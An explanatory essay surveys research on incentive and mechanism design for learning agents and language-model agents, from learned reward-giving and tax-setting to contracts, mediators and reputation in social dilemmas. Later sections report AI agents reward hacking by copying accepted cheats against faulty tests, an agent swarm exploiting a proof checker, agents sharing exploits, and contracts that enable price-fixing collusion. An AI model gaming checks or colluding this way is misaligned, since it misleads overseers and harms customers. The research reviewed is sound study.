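Adding "give a reward" to each program's list of actions is an obvious but poor way to have programs set incentives for each other. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) showed why. A reward changes the receiver's behaviour only after the receiver has learned from it, usually over many later games. But the giver learns from its score in the current game, which giving the reward only lowers.

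Yang and colleagues therefore trained the payments separately from the rest of the giver's behaviour:

1. The agents play a game, and the giver pays the others amounts that depend on what they do.
2. Each receiver adds the payments to its points from the game and updates its policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions.
3. The agents play again with their updated policies.
4. The giver adjusts its payments in the direction that raises its own points in the second game, minus a charge for what it paid out in the first.

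The last step uses the chain rule from calculus. The effect of a payment on the giver's points is

effect of the payment on the receiver's policy × effect of the receiver's policy on the giver's points.

To calculate the first factor, the giver has to know how the receiver learns. In the main experiments, the giver knew this exactly. In another version, it estimated the receiver's policy from the receiver's behaviour, which also worked but took longer.

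One test was a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if another agent pulls a lever, which loses that agent 1 point. The agent at the door can make pulling the lever worthwhile by giving the other agent slightly more than 1 of its 10 points. Agents trained in the new way came close to the best possible total of 9 points, while ordinary learners ended up with negative totals. Learners with a "give a reward" action succeeded in some of the 20 runs and failed in others.

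The charge for giving stops agents from wasting payments. The agents that pulled the lever learned not to pay the agent that left, because paying it gained them nothing, while that agent kept paying them. But the charge can also drive payments to zero before the giver has time to measure their effect. Yang and colleagues left this problem open.

In a harder game, Cleanup, agents earn points by picking apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a river, but cleaning earns no points. One agent learned to clean while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Together they scored almost as much as agents that a central program had trained to maximise their total score.

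Yang and colleagues also paired the apple-picker with scripted agents to test which actions it rewarded. For much of the training, it rewarded an agent that removed waste more than one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. Late in training it began to reward misses too, probably because its usual partner no longer missed and it had "forgotten" the difference. A new partner could then have collected rewards by firing at nothing, so incentives learned with honest partners may not work with dishonest ones.

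The method doesn't make the giver less selfish. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two of these agents learned to cooperate, for a joint score of about −2. When one of them played against an ordinary learner, it paid the learner to cooperate but defected itself, and the joint score fell to about −3. The receivers in these experiments could not refuse a payment.

### Fines and contracts between learners

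*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a program learned by trial and error to reward or penalise two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, at a cost to itself. It began by rewarding cooperation, then switched to penalising defection once cooperation had become common and rewards had become expensive. The same switch follows from Oliver's arithmetic.

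Learners can also punish each other. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) compared direct punishment, by the player harmed by a defection, with third-party punishment, by a bystander. Third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and allowing both produced the most. But direct punishment gave the group the highest total reward.

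Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let agents agree to binding contracts that transfer rewards between them depending on their actions. They proved that, if the range of possible contracts is rich enough and the agents can observe everything in the game, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the group's total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats.

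The token game shows why such a result is plausible. Suppose one player can propose a contract that takes effect only if the other three accept. Without a contract, everyone free-rides and earns 20. The proposer can offer a contract that heavily fines anyone who withholds tokens, so that all four contribute and each earn 32. Any contract that achieved less would gain the proposer less.

However, the highest total may not be shared fairly. The same contract could require each of the others to give the proposer almost 12 tokens. They would still accept, because they would keep slightly more than 20, and the proposer would get nearly 68. Agents also have to find these contracts by learning, which is harder than proving that they exist. Christoffersen and colleagues developed a training method for this purpose.

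### A reward that makes language models contribute

A designer who controls the training can also rewrite the agents' rewards directly. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes! Incentivizing Strategic Cooperation in Multi-LLM Systems*, did this for teams of three small language models that answer a question in turn, each seeing some or all of the earlier answers. The last model's answer counts as the team's. Each model's reward is

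An agent's payoff is (ρ ÷ n) × team score + γ × (own score ÷ target) × team score − cost of its effort − penalty if the team misses its target.

The first three terms form a public goods game with a target, where n is the number of models and ρ acts as the multiplier. The last term is new and raises a model's payoff when its own answer is good, especially if the team does well. Liang and colleagues proved that if ρ, γ and the penalty are large enough, the game has a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every model contributes and the team meets its target.

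The theorem is less surprising given its assumptions. It assumes that a model can't give an empty answer, so every model contributes something. It also requires ρ ÷ n to be greater than the payoff a model gives up to improve quality further. In the token game, the equivalent would be a marginal per capita return above 1, which removes the dilemma. This condition alone gives the last model an incentive to improve, because its score is the team's score. The new term matters more for the earlier models, which affect the team's score only indirectly.

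In tests on school mathematics problems, the method raised a mixed team's accuracy from 79% to 93%. But the strongest of the three models scored 92% alone when given a few worked examples, so most of the improvement came from stopping the team from doing worse than its best member. The tests compared the team with and without the whole method, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the new term. Accuracy also depended heavily on the order in which the models answered, and was only 61% to 72% when the smallest model answered last.

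### Rules that people vote for

Other researchers have used machine learning to find rules for people. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) adapted the four-player token game with its multiplier of 1.6. In their version, one player received 10 coins a round, the other three received between 2 and 10 each, and a "referee" could divide the pot unequally.

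Three simple ways of dividing it give selfish players very different incentives. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, they work out as follows:

| How the referee divides the pot | Payoffs if everyone gives everything (richer player / each poorer player) | Best choice for the richer player if the others give everything | Best choice for a poorer player if the others give everything |
|---|---|---|---|
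| Equally | 6.4 / 6.4 | Give nothing | Give nothing |
| By coins contributed | 16 / 3.2 | Give everything | Give everything |
| By share of endowment contributed | 6.4 / 6.4 | Give nothing | Give everything |

Dividing the pot by coins contributed removes the dilemma but preserves the inequality. Dividing it by share of endowment gives the same payout to a poor player who contributes 2 coins out of 2 and a rich player who contributes 10 out of 10, so the rich player gets back less than they put in. Real players' behaviour largely matched the table. Under the third rule, poorer players learned to contribute more while the richer player did not.

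Koster and colleagues then searched for a rule that people would prefer. They trained neural networks to imitate how thousands of earlier participants played, and assumed that these simulated players would tend to vote for whichever rule paid them more relative to their endowment. A reinforcement learning program learned to divide the pot to maximise the simulated votes. The researchers tested its rule on real people, used the new data to improve the simulated players, and repeated the process.

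The resulting rule mostly rewarded players according to the share of their endowment they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It therefore combined redistribution with a penalty for free-riding. Real players tried this rule and a rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to play again for money:

| Rival | Vote for the learned rule |
|---|---|
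| Equal division | 66.2% |
| Division by coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Division by share of endowment | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The learned rule's narrow win over division by share of endowment is the most informative of the first three comparisons, because division by share of endowment was the strongest of the simple rules in simulations. When endowments were most unequal, the learned rule got only 47.4% of the vote against that rule, so neither clearly won. The human referees responded less than the learned rule to what players contributed, even though they had practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote.

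The comparison with simulated selfish players bears on whether designers should assume that people maximise their own payoff. The program trained on these simulated players learned to pay mainly the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. When real people played under its rule, the richer player soon stopped contributing and everyone suffered. This suggests that the simulated selfish players were a poor guide to how real ones would respond. It doesn't show that real players were generous, because a selfish player could well have stopped too. When all four players had equal endowments, the two learned rules did about equally well.

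### A pool that can run out

The 2022 game started afresh each round, so a bad rule couldn't do lasting damage. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave a manager a pool of 200 units to share among four people. Each person decided how much of their share to return and kept the rest. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could never exceed 200, and the game ended if it ran out.

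If the manager hands out all 200 units, the group can keep the pool full by returning 143 and keeping 57. Over 40 rounds, that earns the group almost 2,300 units. If everyone keeps everything in the first round, they earn 200.

Dividing the pool equally let people free-ride, and only 5% of games ended with all four players still receiving units. Dividing it in proportion to what people had just returned permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing, because they received nothing and so had nothing to return. No game under this rule ended with all four still receiving units.

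A program was trained on simulated players to maximise the group's total earnings. When it was used with real people, total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, and more equal. The program typically cut off people who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It was harsher when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. Like Ostrom's graduated sanctions, these penalties gave people a way back. But the program kept all four players to the end in only about 36% of games, compared with 30% for an even mixture of the equal and proportional rules.

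Koster and colleagues also turned what the program had learned into a simple formula, which mixes the equal and proportional rules. The weight on equal division is

(pool ÷ 200)^22.

This weight is 100% when the pool is full, 32% at 190 units, 10% at 180 and less than 1% at 160. The formula did about as well as the program in one experiment. In another, the group earned more with a retrained program, but the earnings were shared less equally. Players said they preferred the formula and found it fairer and easier to understand. However, that comparison was biased towards the formula, because the researchers explained how it worked but told players only what the program was designed to achieve.

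The simulated players predicted these results well, even for the formula, which was not used in their training. That is good evidence for using them within this game. But all the real players came from Britain or the United States, and a model of how they share flowers in an online game may not predict how farmers share water. A later paper, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), replaces the single pool with a network in which each member has a local pool that overlaps with its neighbours'.

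### Workers who moved their income

None of these programs faced players who were doing their best to game the rule. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) came closer by training both the players and the program that set the rule. Four or ten simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for income. A simulated government set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years and shared the revenue equally among the workers. Each worker learned to maximise its own income after tax, minus the burden of working, while the government learned to maximise a measure of social welfare.

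High earners learned to move income between tax years to pay less. This works if rates are highest on middling incomes, as they were under the schedule the government learned. Suppose a worker can earn 160 coins in each of two years or 320 in one of them:

| Tax rates | Tax on 160 + 160 | Tax on 320 + 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% between 40 and 160 coins, 10% on the rest | 128 | 80 |
| 10% up to 160 coins, 50% above | 32 | 96 |

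Under the first schedule, the worker saves 48 coins by earning everything in one year. Under the second, where rates rise with income, doing so costs 64 coins more. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) report in the preprint that workers did not shift income in this way under a schedule modelled on the US federal income tax, whose rates also rise with income.

The designer therefore has to learn against agents that adapt. A government that trained on workers who always earned 160 a year would expect 128 coins from the first schedule and collect only 80. Data on how people behaved under an old policy don't show how they will respond to a new one, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

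Training the workers and the government together is difficult because each changes the problem the other is trying to solve. Zheng and colleagues first trained the workers without taxes, then gradually introduced random tax rates so that the workers could learn to respond to many rates before the government started optimising them. Welfare still fluctuated widely early in training.

Despite the gaming, the learned taxes scored 12% higher on equality multiplied by productivity, with four workers, than taxes set by a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. But in the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder reduced demand for wood and stone, so the poorest workers earned less even though they never paid that rate.

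But the simulation can prepare a government only for tricks that its programmers have made possible. These workers couldn't hide income, so the learned taxes offer no protection against tax evasion. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), calls itself a proof of concept and does not endorse using its learned policies in the real world.

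### Who chooses the objective

People still have to decide what a rule found by machine learning should maximise. Zheng and colleagues tried two measures of welfare in the same simulated economy. The Saez formula always beat the US-style tax schedule when the measure was workers' utility with extra weight on the poor, but often lost to it when the measure was equality multiplied by productivity.

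Koster and colleagues tried to avoid choosing the objective for other people by letting them vote. But winning votes is also an objective, and it favours the majority. In their unequal games, three poorer players could always outvote one richer player. That may seem fair when the richer player was just lucky, but the same method could harm a minority that was already badly off. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, but somebody would still have to choose those protections.

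Outsiders can also find it hard to tell which objective a program was given. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate a larger version of their system to increase inequality, then use the program's results to hide that decision.

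## Language-model agents under sanctions, reputation, mediators and contracts

The programs that learned to set taxes or share out a pool began with no strategy and developed one from their scores. A language-model agent, meaning a large language model that chooses actions in a game or task, can read the rules in English and start playing at once. Its goals depend on its training and instructions, so a designer can't assume it will maximise its own payoff.

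### Sanctions among copies of one model

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let language models choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group whose members could not. Seven agents running the same model played for 15 rounds. They could see everyone's recent actions but could not talk, and the researchers gave them no goal. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had given people the same choice, with the same multiplier and the same prices for rewards and punishments.

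They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Punishments per reward | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final round) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
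| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The bottom five are the reasoning models. Contributions by o1-mini collapsed to zero, while o3-mini at low and medium effort kept giving about the same amount whatever happened. The results for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, so they could easily be due to chance.

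Llama matched the human average, but the comparison is loose because people played in populations of 12 for 30 rounds. The larger population made free-riding more tempting. If everyone joins one group, a contributed token returns only 0.13 to its owner among 12 players, compared with 0.23 among seven. People also had more rounds in which to overcome that temptation.

Higher contributions did not always bring higher payoffs. Without punishment, the average payoff would be 40 + 0.6 × the average contribution, because rewards only transfer tokens between agents. For o3-mini at high effort, that comes to 47.5 tokens. Its agents earned 37, so punishment must have used up the other 10.5, leaving them with less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. GPT-4o contributed five tokens fewer than Llama but earned slightly more, because it hardly ever punished.

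Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence at all. A simpler explanation for the four ordinary models is that they had nobody to deter, since none of their agents ever contributed five tokens or fewer. Seven copies of Llama therefore can't show whether Llama would fail to deter free-riders, as the cooperators in Gürerk's reward-only groups did. Adding one determined free-rider to the group would test this.

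### Four mechanisms and a theorem

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, mixed different models together and told each one to maximise its own points. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The agents played four games:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. A lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0.
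- The public goods game has three players and a multiplier of 1.5.
- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the cheaper seller gains 2 and the dearer one loses 2. Each therefore wants to undercut the other by one, until both are at 2.

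Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms. Under *repetition*, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under *reputation*, they meet new partners. A simple version shows them each partner's past games, and a detailed version also shows the history of the players that partner faced. Under *mediation*, players may hand their decision to a mediator that has announced what it will do. Under a *contract*, they agree to pay each other depending on how they act.

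The contract is the easiest to work through. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 1.5 points:

| Your choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | 1.5 | 1 |

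Cooperating now earns more whatever the other player does, so it is the dominant choice. Any payment above 1 would make it dominant, but the agents in CoopEval could only write contracts in whole numbers, so they needed at least 2. Once both players cooperate, nobody pays anything, which is the same advantage that Oliver found in penalties.

Delegating to a good mediator never lowers a player's payoff. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. A player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone. If the partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects, as a selfish player would have done anyway.

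Repetition can deter defection because a player who defects may lose future cooperation. With an 80% chance of another round after each one, a player can expect four more rounds on average. Defecting gains 1 point now but loses 1 point in every later round if the partner never forgives it, an expected loss of 4 points. The agents could see only the last three rounds, but even three rounds of retaliation would lose the defector an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95 points, more than the point gained.

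Tewolde and colleagues proved a general version of these arguments for any game with a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that everyone prefers to it. Mediation and contracts can each support the payoffs of the better outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which rules out empty threats. So can repetition and detailed reputation, if the game is likely enough to continue. For simple reputation, they proved only that a Nash equilibrium can support these payoffs. A player who defects to punish a defector looks like a defector to the next partner, and so has a reason not to carry out the threat. They also proved only this weaker result for the three-round histories used in the experiments.

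The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

### What the models achieved

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents captured, on the same scale as normalised efficiency in the punishment experiments.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average |
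|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Simple reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Detailed reputation | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the public goods game, contracts achieved 88% and repetition only 33%, a large difference that the averages don't show. A contract can charge only the free-rider, whereas punishing a free-rider by refusing to contribute also hurts the other contributor, as *When Punishment Pays* argued about human groups.

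Contracts were also easier for the weaker models to use. Every agent proposed a contract and all voted on which to use, so one competent proposal was usually enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least as good as free-riding whatever the others did. Once a contract was in force, agents only had to compare two numbers. Under mediation they still had to choose to delegate, and GPT-4o and Qwen often didn't. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was best but then picked at random to "stay unpredictable".

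Reputation did badly for reasons that the theory doesn't predict. Most models began by defecting in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, so their next partners saw a bad record. They punished bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected, but didn't reward good ones. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. More information made this worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, simple reputation also worked better when the game was less likely to continue, although a payoff maximiser should then care less about its reputation. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models struggle to use long histories.

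The simulator enforced every contract and every mediator's promise perfectly and for free. No agent could misreport what it had done, refuse to pay or bribe the mediator, so the 80% for contracts is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

In the traveller's dilemma, "cooperation" means that two sellers keep their prices high, and the contract that sustains it is a price-fixing agreement. The payoffs also leave out the customers' losses, so anyone who wanted to protect the customers would want the mechanism to fail. Tewolde and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion.

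### Why selection raised cooperation to nearly 100%

Companies and users tend to switch to whichever model does best. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal numbers of the six models and repeatedly increasing the share of those that earned more. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows in proportion to

e^(0.1 × its payoff against the current population).

When one model earns 1 point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10% per step, or roughly 150-fold over 50 steps.

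With no mechanism, this lowered the group's share of the cooperative gain from 7% to 2%. The other models exploited GPT-4o, the only one that still cooperated often (about half the time outside the public goods game), and it died out. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the share rose to between 99% and 100%. Under these rules, the models that could reach an agreement and keep to it earned the most. As the others disappeared, these models met better partners and earned still more.

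In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen had the second-highest earnings at first, when others were overpaying, but finished with the second-lowest. Averaged over the runs, Qwen initially earned 1.78 points, more than the 1.5 each player earns under full cooperation, while Claude earned 0.85, less than the 1 each earns under universal defection. Claude was sometimes too generous with contracts, though its results varied so much that the exact figure is unreliable.

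The simulation reused payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues had already measured and changed only how common each model was, so no model learned anything. It is good evidence that these mechanisms favour the more cooperative of the six models. It doesn't show what would happen if somebody trained a new model to beat the mechanism, as the simulated workers in *The AI Economist* beat the tax system by moving their income between tax years.

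### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues attribute the free-riding they saw to reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defect with or without reasoning. In their games with no mechanism, Qwen and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected about as reliably as the other models.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the agents had different instructions. *Corrupted by Reasoning* gave its agents no goal, so the experiment shows what goal each model assumes. An o1-mini agent decided that it should "maximize my own payoff", while Llama talked about the project's total earnings. CoopEval gave every agent the selfish goal. Defecting in a one-off prisoner's dilemma is the right answer given that goal, so it is little evidence of a model's character.

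GPT-4o took part in both experiments. In the first, where it had no goal, it contributed 69% of its tokens. In CoopEval's public goods game, it free-rode about 80% of the time. The instruction may explain the difference, but so may the 15 rounds and the threat of punishment, which only the first game had. Nobody seems to have varied the instruction alone in these two set-ups, though the experiment would cost little to run.

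The evidence that reasoning lowers contributions is weak, because the reasoning models also differed from the others in size and training. When only the reasoning effort changed, within o3-mini, contributions rose with effort from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although the last figure comes from one run.

Both experiments also used games that appear in language models' training data. CoopEval hid the games' names, but one Gemini agent still recognised "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this with a shared resource whose payoffs the agents have to discover. The agents choose how hard to harvest, can pay to punish each other, and vote each round on a rule written in ordinary language. Models differed systematically in how well they sustained the resource, so recall of textbook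 games doesn't fully explain the differences between them.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer models than those in either experiment. In a different test, researchers tested whether some of these models cheat when they see others cheat.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking is when an AI system games its grading by exploiting a flaw to get a passing score. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions to report faulty tests and not to write code that merely satisfied them. In the team conditions, agents could also read a file of their teammates' submissions.

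Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the task | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code which passes the tests is accepted | 44% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

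The jump from 7% to 94% exaggerates the influence of teammates, because the agents in teams had also read the sentence about acceptance. When both conditions included that sentence, a single accepted cheat raised Luna's rate from 44% to 96%. The contrast is clearer for the older GPT-4.1, whose rate rose from 9% to 86%.

A payoff maximiser could learn from an accepted cheat both how to do it and that nobody enforces the rule. The parents in Haifa may have drawn the second conclusion from their fine. The method alone mattered much less, since showing lone agents a working cheat with no source raised cheating only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. A selfish agent should not copy a cheat that was rejected, but many agents did, including most of those in the experiments that changed only the label. Rejection reduced copying but came nowhere near stopping it, and the agents seem to have been partly imitating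 what they were shown.

Vaid also placed 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted cheater was enough for cheating to reach 30% of the agents within four rounds, but it stayed at 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. After a warning about a cheat, 20% of agents cheated if it was still unlabelled, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

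Cheating did not spread to the networks' second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new task in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore be a simple precaution.

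Something similar has happened outside a controlled experiment. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a flaw in the checker, the platform automatically saved that agent's accepted proofs to a shared library, and other agents found them there. The swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. It is harder to tell who influenced whom in such cases than in Vaid's experiment, where Vaid decided which agents saw what. In another incident, agents found a message board where others shared exploits, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that they probably found it only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

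### Better institutions or better agents

In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper featured at an ICML workshop, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test models together with the institutions they work in. Agents that each behave well alone can still exhaust a shared resource or get stuck in rounds of retaliation. The researchers recommend sanctions that agents can understand, that fit the offence and that can be reversed, rather than more punishment. This seems wise given how punishment affected o3-mini's earnings.

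*Institutional AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that well-designed rules can make compliance each agent's best response "regardless of internal preferences". I don't think this can be right as stated, since a best response depends on what the agent prefers. Fining an agent points does nothing if it doesn't care about points, and an agent that copies cheats that were rejected isn't responding to incentives in the way the argument requires. The rule also has to detect violations, and an institution can reward the wrong behaviour, as Vaid's faulty test did.

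The best evidence for institutions is that the same six models, with the same selfish instruction, went from 7% to 80% of the cooperative gain when they could sign contracts. A cooperative disposition is more fragile, because a user can override it with one line in a prompt and, without a mechanism, cooperative models lose out to selfish ones. Training also protects a group only if every company whose agents take part trains them to cooperate. Prompts are not a substitute for enforcement either. A separate paper on language models that collude as sellers, also titled *Institutional AI* (2026), argues that instructions don't bind agents as institutions do, and Vaid's agents broke a rule written in their instructions.

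The best evidence for dispositions comes from the same experiments by Vaid. Claude Opus 5.5 faced the same faulty test and the same accepted cheats, and reported the fault in all 84 cases. None of the rule changes Vaid tried worked as well on the other models. This was one model on one kind of task, and Vaid cites a study in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. But the result shows that an agent's training can make up for a flaw in the rules that their designer missed.

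Incentives may also damage the dispositions they are meant to support. Che and Wu (2026) report in *Greed Is Learned* that reinforcement learning can lead a model to put a visible payoff, such as a balance or a score, ahead of its real task, and that the habit carries over to new areas. This resembles crowding out, except that the change happens in training. It is a reason to be careful about training agents with visible fines and rewards, even when these produce the intended behaviour.

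Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes running matched populations of agents under different institutions. Using several models in each would show how much of the difference in outcomes comes from the rules and how much from the agents.

In the token game, an agent contributes when q × f + v > 0.6, where q is the detection rate, f is the fine per token withheld and v is the value the agent places on contributing. With a fine of 2.4 and agents that place no value on contributing, the detection rate has to be above 25%. If training gives every agent v = 0.4, a rate just over 8% is enough. But an agent with v = 0 that joins a system with this lower rate gains about 0.4 on average for every token it withholds. An institution open to anyone's agents therefore has to set its inspections for the most selfish agent it might admit, and rely on good dispositions only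 for violations it cannot detect.
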